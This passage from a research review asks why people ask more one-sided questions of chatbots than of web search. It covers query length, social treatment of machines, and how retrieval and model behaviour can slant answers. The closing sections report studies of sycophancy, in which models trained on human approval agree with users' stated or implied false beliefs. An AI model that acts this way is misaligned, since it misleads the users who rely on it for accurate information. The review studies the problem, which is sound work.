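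The effect size, d, is smaller for ChatGPT than for Google on nuclear energy and larger on crime rates, but the studies can't establish that the platform caused these differences. The two columns come from separate studies with separate participants, and nobody randomly assigned people to a platform. Google users typed a term and saw whatever Google returned that day, with links they could open, while ChatGPT readers saw an answer that the researchers had already generated. Because d divides the shift in belief by the spread of opinion in each sample, it can also differ between studies when the shift is the same.

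More importantly for the 2024 result, no one in Study 3 wrote a query. The study shows that a chatbot's answer can pass a question's slant on to the reader, much as a page of links can, but not whether people ask more slanted questions of a chatbot than of a web search engine.

### How much of a belief survives because of the query

In Study 4, Leung and Urminsky asked 751 people what they believed about caffeine and health and had each write a Google search term. Half then searched with their own term, and the other half searched with the broad term "caffeine health benefits and risks". Prior beliefs predicted the direction of the terms people wrote (r = 0.22). They also predicted beliefs after the search, with a slope of 0.64 for people using their own terms and 0.55 for people using the broad one. A slope of 0.64 means that two people who started one point apart ended up 0.64 points apart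 on average.

These slopes appear to understate the difference. They differ by 0.09 (0.64 − 0.55), but the paper reports a difference of 0.14. The printed degrees of freedom suggest that each slope comes from a model that also included the direction of the search term, which would remove the part of the link that ran through the query. Leung and Urminsky estimate that part at 0.045. Adding it back raises the slope for people who used their own terms to about 0.69, which is 0.14 above 0.55.

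On that reading, the broad term weakened the link between prior and later beliefs by about a fifth. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.029), and the true reduction could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice as large. Either way, most of the link remained, so one-sided queries explain only a modest part of why people keep their prior beliefs after searching. The rest needn't be bias, since someone with good reasons for a view shouldn't abandon it after one page of search results.

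In Study 5, Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, summarise what they found and choose an energy drink to take home. Of those assigned to search for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink over the decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those assigned to search for risks. That's a large effect for one search, though the students chose straight after reading and only a free drink was at stake.

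### When the effect should appear

Leung and Urminsky expect the narrow search effect under three conditions:

- People hold biased beliefs that shape their search terms.
- The system gives different results depending on the direction of the query.
- People's beliefs are malleable enough to change with what they read.

Studies of Google generally support the second condition. *It matters how you google it?* (2024) used automated agents to compare how search queries and search history affect results about immigration and climate. The sources differed substantially between queries but not between search histories. Ekström, Madison and colleagues (2023), in *The search query filter bubble*, had Swedish participants rate the political leaning of 48 queries and of the top six Google results for each. The query's leaning explained 36% of the variation in the results' leaning. The condition can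 fail for particular queries, as when Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing rewrote "nuclear energy is good" as a search for pros and cons.

The third condition is doubtful for politics. Leung and Urminsky warn that their findings may not extend to strong views that people resist changing, and in the 2024 comparison attitudes hardly changed on any system. People with firm political views may write one-sided queries and get one-sided results without their views changing much.

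### Why the 2024 web searchers looked neutral

The web searchers in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues had an average confirmatory query score of 1.46%. The formula for Study 1a gives a roughly comparable score, f × (a − b), or r × √f, which is about 4% for crime rates, 14% for coronavirus and between 6% and 9% for the other four topics. On this measure, the two papers' results differ less than they seem to. But the web searchers' true average was probably no higher than about 6%, and five of the six Study 1a estimates are above that, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

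The topic may also affect how often prior beliefs enter search terms. In *Google, How Should I Vote?* (Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024), 1,100 Swiss citizens wrote the queries they would use to look up two pension proposals before a national vote. Of the 6,427 usable queries, 89.7% were neutral and 6.4% took one side. Even if every one-sided query had matched its writer's view, the confirmatory query score would have been only 6.4%. But supporters were no more likely than opponents to write positive queries, and no less likely to write negative ones.

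The lack of selective exposure in the Swiss pension searches may be best explained by the ballot proposal having a name that people could type. Most of the neutral queries consisted of that name, part of it or a general reference to the vote. Leung and Urminsky expect beliefs to have no effect where "shared, prominent cues" determine what everyone types. The question "Should sanctuary cities receive federal funding?" also supplies keywords, whereas someone wondering where gas prices are heading may well type "up" or "down". Vziatysheva and colleagues suggest instead that pensions are not polarising enough to produce selective exposure. That can't be the full explanation, because gas prices and caffeine are hardly more polarising, and beliefs did affect search terms on those topics.

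In their scoring, Sharma and colleagues counted a query only if it visibly took a side, but beliefs can affect wording in other ways. In a Dutch survey of 1,994 people, *Searching differently?* (2024) found that queries about immigration and climate change were related to people's political positions, though differently for each issue. People who felt more positive about immigration were more likely to use humanitarian terms, which a coder looking for arguments for or against a policy might well call neutral. For *Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* (2024), Habib, Stoldt and colleagues had 227 American students write queries about abortion. Students on opposite sides chose different words, although their queries didn't differ in style or in overall meaning as measured by software. When the researchers repeated the searches on a lab computer, without the students' search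 histories, the wording alone led to different results.

The link is much stronger in studies that ask people to choose from a list of queries. Ekström and colleagues asked 54 people to pick one of six queries on each of eight topics, and political leaning explained 12% to 39% of the variation in their choices on seven of the topics. But the lists gave people little chance to be neutral. On immigration, the options ranged from "immigration a gain" to "immigration repatriation", and raters had placed none of the six near the middle. A list also made some difference in the Swiss study of the referendum on the economy's environmental impact. Voting intention had no effect there, but people who doubted that humans cause climate change were more likely to pick opposing queries from the list (Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *How beliefs, knowledge, and intuition affect the way we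 search?*). Search engines' autocomplete suggestions might have a similar effect, but neither the 2024 experiment nor Study 1a would have detected it.

The number of queries may have mattered too. Study 1a collected one term per topic, while Sharma and colleagues required at least three queries, which gave people time to look up the other side. However, Leung and Urminsky found in a later study that asking people to search a second time did not weaken the link between their prior and final beliefs.

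Topic could also change the score for chat. If people's searches about gas prices lean more than their searches about sanctuary cities, their chatbot queries may too. Participants in Study 1a gave only Google search terms, so the study can't show whether chat would still produce a gap on topics where keyword queries already lean.

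## Longer and more expressive queries

Sharma and colleagues' first explanation for their result is that people tend to type whole sentences in a chat. Sentences have room for reasons and judgements, which reveal the writer's side when two or three keywords might not.

Here is one question about student loans, written in several ways:

| Query | Words | Side it takes |
|---|---|---|
| student loan forgiveness | 3 | None |
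| What are the main arguments for and against forgiving student loan debt? | 12 | None |
| I paid off my loans by working two jobs, so why should my taxes pay off everyone else's? | 18 | Against forgiveness |
| student loan forgiveness unfair | 4 | Against forgiveness |

The same person could have written all four queries. An opponent of forgiveness would get a confirmatory query score of zero for typing the three keywords and 100% for typing the 18-word complaint, despite holding the same opinion. But adding the keyword "unfair" also raises the score to 100%, and the 12-word sentence leaves it at zero. So the explanation holds only if chat makes queries longer and the extra words express opinions rather than add detail or ask for both sides.

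In the 2024 paper's study, one participant wrote, "College here in the USA is disgusting overpriced and greedy", and asked whether that, rather than forgiving some of the debt, was the real issue. Few people would type this into a keyword search box. The full message is 33 words long, and Google ignores everything after the 32nd word, according to *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025).

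The message is expressive, but it's hard to tell whether its writer supports loan forgiveness. A supporter who thinks forgiveness doesn't go far enough might write it, and so might an opponent who thinks forgiveness doesn't address the real problem. Sharma and colleagues don't report how they coded it. Another chat user asked for "the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities", which is clearly one-sided but short enough for any search box.

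### The spoken-search study

The idea came from a 2018 paper on spoken search by Johanne Trippas and others, which Sharma and colleagues had cited as a reason to expect more opinionated queries in chat. That paper and a preliminary report, *How Do People Interact in Conversational Speech-Only Search Tasks* (Trippas, Spina and colleagues, 2017), draw on the dataset *Spoken Conversation Search*.

Thirteen pairs of people took part in a lab study. One person in each pair had a search task and the other had a computer with a search engine. They could talk but not see each other, and the person at the computer was supposed to type exactly what they heard.

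Spoken requests averaged 15 words. They were shortest for simple factual tasks, such as where cinnamon comes from (12 words), and longest for tasks that required some analysis, such as comparing alcohol consumption between countries (17 words). After the researchers removed words that weren't useful as search terms, an average of only 0.8 to 3.2 words per request remained, depending on the type of task. One participant, for example, made a false start while asking the other to "just type in" a query about recycling car tires. Someone typing into a chat box can delete a false start before sending it.

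Some participants talked around what they wanted to know, which Trippas and colleagues compare to "babbling". People who search this way can easily include their opinions. Others dictated what were in effect long keyword queries, carefully built and including alternative spellings and a date range.

The preliminary report is good evidence that people use more words when they speak to a human intermediary, but it does little to show that the extra words reveal a stance. Topics such as cinnamon, old tires and alcohol statistics don't give people much to take sides on, and the report neither measures subjectivity nor includes a comparison group that typed.

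Speaking to a machine doesn't always make people expressive either. Ido Guy (2016), in *Searching by Talking*, found that voice queries were closer to natural language than typed ones, but still far from the way people normally phrase questions. Trippas, Gallagher and Mackenzie (2024), in *Re-evaluating the Command-and-Control Paradigm in Conversational Search Interactions*, analysed about 600,000 interactions between 173 people and Google Assistant and found that most were simple commands.

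### How much people type

Typed queries differ in length too. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) cites an old log of about 15 million queries to MSN Search, a predecessor of Bing. The queries averaged 2.4 words, and 90.3% had fewer than five. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* cites a 2020 estimate that 82% of US queries had three words or fewer. By contrast, most messages in the chat logs that Amani and colleagues collected had more than 20 terms.

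That comparison exaggerates the difference, because people also use chatbots for work they would never give to a search engine, such as editing text. *Search Arena* (2025) separates prompts by purpose, using data from 11,650 people who tried LLMs with web search. Prompts averaged 85.1 words for text processing, 72.7 for analysis, 24.7 for explanation and 16.3 for factual lookup. Factual lookups are probably the fairest comparison with keyword search, and they're still about seven times as long as the MSN queries.

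Averages also hide a lot of variation. In *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), questions to a legal chatbot averaged 224 characters, but the median was only 117, because a few people pasted in documents or email histories. Others typed "rent" or "divorce", as they would in a search engine. *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025) found that people looking for datasets wrote 21.8 words per message in one task and 33.5 in another, and that their messages got shorter as the session went on.

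These figures come from different people doing different things, so they can't show that the interface caused the difference. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) comes closer because it randomly assigned people to a search engine or an LLM-based search tool. Participants had to look up two measurements for each of two vehicles. Those using the LLM wrote fewer queries per task (1.9 against 2.5), but more complex ones. This is fairly good evidence that the interface changes how people write queries. But participants used the extra words to request more facts, such as a second measurement or the same measurement for a second car, not to express opinions.

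It's also unclear which features of a chat interface make people write more. The shape of the box may contribute, since older experiments found that people typed longer queries into a box with several lines than into a single line. The assistant's manner could also matter. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave 26 people three versions of the same model with different personalities. Users took more turns with the methodical version and contributed a larger share of the words. The larger share may partly reflect the length of the assistant's replies, since the extraverted version gave longer ones.

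Sharma and colleagues say that chat queries in their experiment were more verbose and expressive than the web searches. They give no word counts or ratings of subjectivity, so the size of either difference is unknown.

### Opinions in ChatGPT prompts

*Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (Xue, Oh and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on what people put in their messages. In November 2024, the researchers recruited 937 US adults and randomly assigned each one of six topics. Three were controversial (COVID-19 boosters, climate change and immigration) and three were not (artificial sweeteners, microplastics and highway infrastructure). Participants had to imagine their neighbours discussing the topic and gather information from ChatGPT, over at least five turns, so that they could join in. This produced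 747 usable conversations with 4,154 prompts.

Most people asked plain questions. Only 179 of the 747 participants with usable conversations (24%) used any of the eight prompting strategies that the researchers looked for, such as giving context, requesting sources or asking ChatGPT to adopt a persona. The paper's figure of 19.1% is a share of all 937 participants. Giving context, the strategy most like the expressive messages that Sharma and colleagues describe, appeared in just 2.1% of prompts. The share may be even lower in ordinary use, because participants tended to repeat the story about the neighbours.

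Software also scored the user's side of each conversation for several styles, including "self-revealing", which means sharing one's own experiences and opinions. The self-revealing score averaged 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 0.49, so most conversations must have scored close to 0 or 1. The software therefore classed roughly two in five users as revealing something about themselves. That share is much higher than 2.1%, although some of these users may have mentioned only their imaginary neighbours.

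Xue and colleagues report that users' style was the same on controversial and non-controversial topics. If chatting draws out people's opinions, it should presumably do so more for immigration than for highways, so this is some evidence against the mechanism. The evidence is weak because they give no figures for users' style by topic, and their instructions may have evened out the differences. Participants assigned to immigration, for example, read that they wanted to inform their neighbours about the pros and cons.

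A style score is also a poor measure of slant. One prompt was both self-revealing and one-sided: the participant began, "I love stevia and use it primarily", then asked for convincing information about how awful artificial sweeteners are. But another participant asked ChatGPT why it defended illegal immigration, in a prompt the paper lists as an example of a fact-oriented style. Someone else took a side without revealing anything personal, by asking for a short summary of how to convince people that the new COVID-19 booster is worth getting.

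Xue and colleagues' study had no web search group, so it can't show whether the same people would have written more neutral queries in a search engine. But they asked participants about their attitudes beforehand, so coding the 4,154 prompts as consonant or dissonant with those attitudes would show whether the longer or more self-revealing prompts were also more one-sided.

### Whether length explains the gap

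Nobody appears to have tested whether query length or expressiveness explains the gap in selective exposure between chat and web search. The explanation also has two versions, with different implications.

One possible explanation is that chat only reveals a bias that keyword searchers also have. The 2024 data offer slight evidence for this. Web searchers wrote balanced queries but clicked an average of 4.48 links to consonant articles and 3.28 to dissonant ones, even though the database held almost equal numbers of supporting and opposing articles. Sharma and colleagues don't report whether that difference was statistically significant. If the difference is real, web searchers had a preference that their queries didn't show.

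In the other version, writing sentences changes what people ask for. Someone who starts by complaining about their loan payments may end up with a more one-sided question than they would have asked in three words. The bias is then partly new, and it could affect the answer because the model responds to the wording.

The published figures allow a rough check on the first version, that chat only makes opinions more visible. If so, web searchers should write fewer one-sided queries than chat users, but those queries should favour their own side as often as in chat, about four to one. In the simplest pattern that reproduces the web searchers' average score of 1.46% and standard deviation of 14.60 points, five people lean toward their own view by one query and three lean away from it by one. Five to three is closer to an even split than to four to one, but with only eight people this could easily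 be chance.

Without recruiting anyone new, researchers could reduce each of the roughly 265 chat queries from the 2024 experiment to its keywords and have coders score the shortened versions without knowing where they came from. "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities" would become "arguments favor sanctuary cities", which is still consonant for a supporter. If most of the slant disappeared, it came from the extra words. If most of it remained, chat users must have been asking for different things, and the extra words would matter much less.

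Knowing the order of the queries would also help. If messages get shorter during a session, as they did in *Data Discovery using LLMs*, and longer messages let users express more opinions, then the first message should usually be the most one-sided.

A proper test would vary query length directly. Researchers could randomly assign people to a list of links or a chat, both using the same retrieval method, then limit half of each group to four words per query and require at least 12 from the other half. If length is the cause, chat users limited to four words should ask one-sided questions about as rarely as ordinary web searchers, and web searchers required to write at least 12 words should ask them about as often as ordinary chat users. If chat users still asked more one-sided questions than web searchers at the same length, something else about chatting would have to explain the difference.

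One weakness of this design is that a four-word limit also makes it harder to ask for both sides. Adding a comparison at a fixed length, in which some people state their reason for asking and others write only the question, would separate expressiveness from length. To detect that a word limit cuts the original gap in half, the experiment would need about 260 people in each of the four main groups.

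It would be easier to check in ordinary chat logs whether longer messages are more one-sided, but this can't replace the experiment. People with strong opinions may write more in any interface, which would make length and slant correlated even if neither caused the other.

### Search boxes that take sentences

People can now type full sentences into Google and get a written answer, much as they do with a chatbot. Rijo (2026), in *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer*, reports the company's figure but questions the lack of a baseline for such claims. If the baseline is three words, AI searches would average about nine words, well short of the 16.3 for factual lookups in *Search Arena*.

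It's hard to tell how common these longer searches are. Kerhoas (2026), in *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports*, looked at more than 400 advertising accounts and found no clear shift toward longer queries. But as the title suggests, search terms reports contain very little AI search activity, so they could have missed a shift.

If length and expressiveness explain the gap, the gap should be shrinking as people write longer queries in search engines. A person who types an 18-word complaint about student loans would reveal as much of their opinion to Google as to ChatGPT.

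## Treating the system as a social partner

The second explanation Sharma and colleagues suggest is that chatting resembles a social interaction, and people in conversation offer opinions as well as requests. Someone who asks a friend about sanctuary cities will often mention their own view, but hardly anyone does this with a library catalogue. Sharma and colleagues raise this only as a possibility, and they didn't measure how social the chat felt to participants.

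In the paper's example, a participant wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please", and then asked for the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities. The "yeah" presumably accepts an offer in the system's previous message, which the paper doesn't quote. If that message offered the arguments in favor, the participant was following the system's suggestion, but coders would still count the reply as the participant's own one-sided query. Taking turns can therefore carry a stance from one message to the next, especially if the system's messages already support the user's view. Keyword search returns a list of links, with no offer for the user to accept.

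### Politeness toward a desktop computer

The idea that people treat machines socially comes largely from Clifford Nass and his colleagues, who called their research "computers are social actors" (CASA). They claimed that people respond to social cues automatically, because human brains evolved in a world where only living things gave such cues. They didn't claim that people believe computers have feelings. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass defended a very strong version of the idea, in which people treat computers, television and new media as real people and places.

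In the best-known experiment, from 1994, Nass and his colleagues tested whether people are polite to computers in the way they are to interviewers. People usually judge an interviewer more kindly when the interviewer asks for their opinion in person than when someone else asks. Heyselaar (2023) describes the procedure in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. A computer taught Stanford students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and praised its own teaching. It had no face or voice and never called itself "I". Students then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. With ten students per group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other.

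*Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of research on animated assistants, reports similar effects in later experiments. People preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer on their own color-coded team.

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people and found no difference between the groups, which both averaged 5.7. A 95% interval calculated from the group sizes runs from about d = −0.4 to d = 0.3, so a small politeness effect is still possible, but not one close to the original d of about 1.6.

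Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially only to emerging technology and stop once it becomes familiar. Earlier studies fit this only loosely. People responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and not to robots in 2021, but they also didn't respond socially to a text chatbot in 2003, when few people had used one. The original experiment, with 20 people in the two groups, may have greatly overestimated the effect. Heyselaar also notes that people today may assume all computers are connected, and so be polite whichever one they use.

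It's unclear what this means for LLMs. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that CASA should apply to LLMs because they are still emerging and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. The argument about cues is plausible, since a chatbot can joke, apologise and call itself "I", but the argument about novelty is getting weaker as people get used to chatbots. In *The Decision to Verify*, a 2026 experiment, 104 of 199 participants used them every day.

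People also don't simply apply human rules to machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used two economic games about dividing money and found that people thought an LLM acting on someone's behalf should be neither ungenerous nor too generous, which differed from their standard for a human. *One size fits all?* found that people were less considerate toward robots than toward other people.

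Even if people treat chatbots socially, they won't necessarily ask more one-sided questions. Politeness often means keeping quiet about politics, particularly with strangers. *All Work and No Play?* (Liao, Hussain et al., 2018) cites a lab study in which people shared opinions much less often with a conversational agent than with a human. However, the relevant comparison here is with a search engine, and people could share far fewer opinions with a chatbot than with a human but still more than in a search box.

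### Who talks to a machine

People differ in how far they treat a machine as someone to talk to. Liao, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *What Can You Do?*, called this social-agent orientation, meaning a preference for humanised social interaction with a software agent. They studied a workplace assistant for 17 days, using logs, surveys and interviews, and found that they could infer users' orientation from their behaviour.

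People low in social-agent orientation want answers that look like search results, and long conversations may put them off. People high in it want natural conversation and an agent with more personality. *CA paper No.3*, a reader's published notes on the 2016 study, adds that these people also wanted more subjective and opinionated answers. This preference is the most direct link to selective exposure, although people who want an agent to have opinions don't necessarily want it to share theirs.

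Whether people greet a system may be enough to show whether they treat it as a social partner. Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi (2010), in *Receptionist or Information Kiosk*, analysed 1,180 interactions with a robot receptionist at Carnegie Mellon University. Visitors typed their questions, and about half began by greeting the robot. Those who greeted it typed more words (12.6 against 8.4) and took more turns (5.5 against 3.2). They were also politer, made more small talk and disclosed more about themselves. The robot responded to everyone's opening message the same way, so it probably didn't cause the difference. But it had a face and a life story that included a girlfriend and a dog, which invites more small talk than a search page does. Visitors with time to spare may also have been more likely both to greet the robot and to keep talking to it.

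If the social explanation is right, people high in social-agent orientation should ask more one-sided questions in chat than in web search, while people low in it should ask similar questions in both. Suppose half of chat users are high in it, like the half who greeted the robot, and they account for the whole 13.5-point gap between plain chat and web search. Their gap would then be 27 points, or about one extra consonant query per person.

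Nobody appears to have tested whether people who treat the system as a social partner show more selective exposure. Sharma and colleagues asked participants how useful and trustworthy they found conversational AI and how often they used it, but not whether they liked talking to it. They could look for greetings, thanks and small talk in their chat logs and check whether users who wrote these had higher confirmatory query scores. This would be only a rough test, since some people are polite out of habit.

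### Warmth and checking answers

*The Decision to Verify* tested whether a chatbot's friendly manner affects what people do with its answers. The researchers gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot, and half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and a closing offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could message the chatbot or look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

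Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking was mostly a personal habit, as 82 people visited non-AI websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check.

A warm manner seemed to roughly double the odds that people would agree with the chatbot's wrong answers (p = 0.030). The researchers suggest that warmth nudges people toward the chatbot's answer when they're uncertain. But warmth may increase agreement more generally, or the result may be due to chance, because warmth raised the odds of agreeing with right answers by nearly as much (p = 0.057) and the effect across all answers was not significant (p = 0.077).

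These results don't show whether warmth makes people's questions more one-sided. The task questions had correct answers, participants didn't report prior attitudes, and they saw the chatbot's answer before writing anything. Almost 60% never messaged the chatbot. If the result carried over to political topics, a friendly tone would mainly affect how readily people accepted an answer, including a one-sided answer to a one-sided question.

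Participants were no more likely to write to the warm chatbot than to the neutral one (p = 0.39), even though the warm one invited them to continue after every answer. This counts slightly against the social explanation, but the two chatbots may have been too similar to test it well. Participants rated even the neutral one fairly warm, at 4.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. If ordinary chatbots already feel social, adding emojis may not change much.

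### Personality and what people type

Abukar and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4.1 with sociable, methodical and neutral personalities. Participants used a different version for each of three tasks, to plan a trip to Turkey, choose a smartphone and assess a claim about a three-day detox diet. They wrote their own questions, producing 78 conversations. They also completed a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, a standard set that includes extraversion and conscientiousness.

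Neither trait reliably predicted how much people wrote, how many turns they took or how many questions they asked. More extraverted people tended to write slightly longer messages, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.085). With only 26 people, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. Extraversion also differs from social-agent orientation, since someone who is talkative with people can still be curt with software.

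The sociable version didn't get people to write more either. Judging from the published averages, participants wrote about 27 words per turn to the sociable and neutral versions and 24 to the methodical one. They took slightly more turns with the methodical version, so they wrote roughly 115 words per conversation with all three. If a sociable manner encourages people to volunteer opinions, they must have written less of something else.

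Personality mattered more for trust. The more extraverted people were relative to their conscientiousness, the more they trusted the sociable version compared with the methodical one (p = 0.019). Trust also depended on the task (p = 0.037). Participants trusted the sociable version most for the trip, the neutral one for the phone and the methodical one for the diet. One participant shopping for a phone had expected "more technical dialogue, less emotions".

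Abukar and colleagues did not code whether questions favored one side, and holiday planning gives people little to take sides on. Most participants were young men with a background in computing. But the results for trust suggest a human-like assistant could encourage some people to share their views and discourage others, so an average across all users could hide both effects.

### Chat search as a tool

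Alternatively, most people may use chat search as a tool and mean very little by "please" and "thank you". About half the visitors to the robot receptionist did not greet it. Most plain chat queries in the 2024 experiment probably took neither side, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally treat the system as someone to share opinions with.

Social talk with a chatbot can also have a practical purpose. *All Work and No Play?* describes Chip, a chatbot that answered questions from 377 new employees at a large company for six weeks. Social talk made up 36% of the logs, but the designers gave Chip a personality and had it send reminders, both of which encourage chat. Liao and colleagues also warn that such messages may not mean what they would between people, since someone who asks a chatbot a silly question may be testing what it can do.

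The tool view can also explain "Yeah, give me that information please", because accepting an offer is easier than thinking of a new question. People accept a receipt from a cash machine without treating the machine as a social partner. On this view, a plain search page with buttons for suggested follow-up questions would carry a user's stance into the next query just as well.

The average confirmatory query score was almost the same whether or not the chat included links to sources. This slightly supports the tool view, since links make a chat look more like a search engine and might therefore reduce social behaviour. The evidence is weak because the chat with links was still a conversation.

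Each view could be right about different people. The gap in selective exposure between chat and web search is small enough that a minority who treat the chatbot as a social partner could produce it, even if everyone else used it as a tool.

### The same answers behind two interfaces

A better test would put the same model and answers behind a plain interface and a human-like one. In the human-like version, an assistant with a name and a picture would greet users and refer to itself as "I". In the plain version, the answers would appear as unsigned text below a search box. Both would accept follow-up questions and have text boxes of the same size. If the social explanation is right, people using the human-like version should ask more one-sided questions, especially if they are high in social-agent orientation. If the tool view is right, questions in the two versions should be about equally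 one-sided.

Keeping the answers the same is difficult because they depend on what each person asks. One solution is to generate a neutral answer to every question and then reword it for the human-like version, as *The Decision to Verify* did for its warm chatbot. Any offer of more information would have to appear in both versions. Otherwise, a difference in scores might come from people accepting offers.

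Like a direct replication, the experiment would need about 130 people per group, and considerably more to test whether the effect depends on social-agent orientation.

Existing studies have used parts of this design. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* compares stronger and weaker human-like cues in an AI source of health information. It measures trust and social presence (the sense that someone else is there), not the questions people ask. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, gave all participants the same interaction but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers.

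Researchers could run a similar experiment on search by describing the same page as a "search tool" to some people and an "assistant" to others. This would change only what people thought they were writing to, but anyone who recognised the page as a chatbot might ignore the label.

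## How the wording of a query changes the model's answer

A one-sided question does little harm if the answer covers both sides, as may have happened in the 2024 comparison, where the chat system had instructions to stay neutral. Without such instructions, a slanted query may lead the software to retrieve more documents that support the user's view, and the model may then favor that view when it writes the answer.

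### How stance affects retrieval

The chat system in that experiment searched by meaning, as many RAG systems do. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It does the same with the query, and the system fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

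**similarity = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)**

Here q is the query's vector, d is the document's, q · d is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching numbers), and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are their lengths. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, one for how much a text is about funding sanctuary cities and one for its stance. An article in favor might be (2, 1) and an article against (2, −1). The neutral query "sanctuary city funding", at (4, 0), has a similarity of 0.89 to both. The query "benefits of sanctuary city funding", at (4, 1), has a similarity of 0.98 to the supporting article and 0.76 to the opposing one. Even a modest gap matters because the system fetches only the closest passages. If the database held ten articles of each kind and the system fetched five, all five would be supportive.

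Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none reserved for stance, and stance usually matters much less than in this example. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, used three embedding models to retrieve arguments that either supported or attacked a claim, as specified. With the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Removing the word that specified the side changed the similarity to these arguments by only 0.036 on average. Extra training on matched pairs of arguments cut this error rate to 2%, so vectors can represent stance, but ordinary embedding models mostly represent topic.

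This suggests that a one-sided query will often bring up both sides. However, an instruction such as "find arguments supporting" names a side without using that side's vocabulary, whereas a query about a policy's "benefits" uses a word that its supporters also use. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that embedding-based retrievers favor documents that repeat the query's wording. A query about benefits could therefore bring up mostly supportive articles, even if the embedding model is barely sensitive to stance. Likewise, the query "sanctuary cities increase crime" should bring up articles that debunk the claim as well as articles that make it, since both repeat it.

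If the retrieved documents are one-sided, the answer probably will be too. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that the more faithfully a model follows its sources, the more likely it is to reproduce their mix of stances. Following the sources protects against invented facts but doesn't make the answer balanced. Balanced sources don't guarantee a balanced answer either, because every sentence can have support in the sources while the answer as a whole amplifies one side's framing. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) tests this by giving models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article and checking which article's selectively chosen facts they repeat.

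### Why training on approval can produce sycophancy

Sycophancy is the main way a slant can enter when the model writes its answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that users can state a view outright ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or imply it through a question ("why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?"). A view can also emerge over several messages.

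The usual explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of two answers from a model they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training makes the first model agree more often.

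In the idealised version of this process that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the probability of each possible answer changes as follows:

**new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)**

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how strongly training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher. With β = 1, training multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by about 2.72, so their share rises from 30% to 54%. With β = 2, it rises to 76%. But if the model had initially agreed only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 would raise that share to less than 3%. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the model had no firm answer.

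The same formula would reduce sycophancy if people reliably preferred corrections. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favored agreement and that these reward gaps shifted the models' behavior in every setup they tested.

### Asking and telling

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how much a user's phrasing matters when the claim stays the same. They used a model to write 40 yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, none with a clear answer, and to turn each into ten statements. With the original questions, this made 440 prompts. Two of the ten were plain statements, one affirming the claim and one denying it. The other eight affirmed or denied it as a belief or a conviction, in the first person ("I believe") or the third ("the user believes").

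GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times, in 150 to 200 words. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded every answer from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement, for a maximum score of 15. The table shows the estimated effect of each wording after adjusting for topic, model, grader and length. Higher numbers mean more sycophancy.

| Wording | Example | Estimated effect |
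|---|---|---|
| Question | Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds? | −2.93 |
| Plain statement | Couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. | −0.14 |
| Belief | I believe (or "the user believes") that they do. | 0.72 |
| Conviction | I am convinced (or "the user is convinced") that they do. | 0.82 |

Sycophancy rose with the certainty expressed in the query, as Dubois and colleagues say, but by far the largest increase came from turning a question into a plain statement, which multiplied the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 16. Expressing the claim as a belief multiplied the odds by another 2.4, and going from belief to conviction raised them by only about 10%. First-person wording raised them by about 25% compared with third-person wording.

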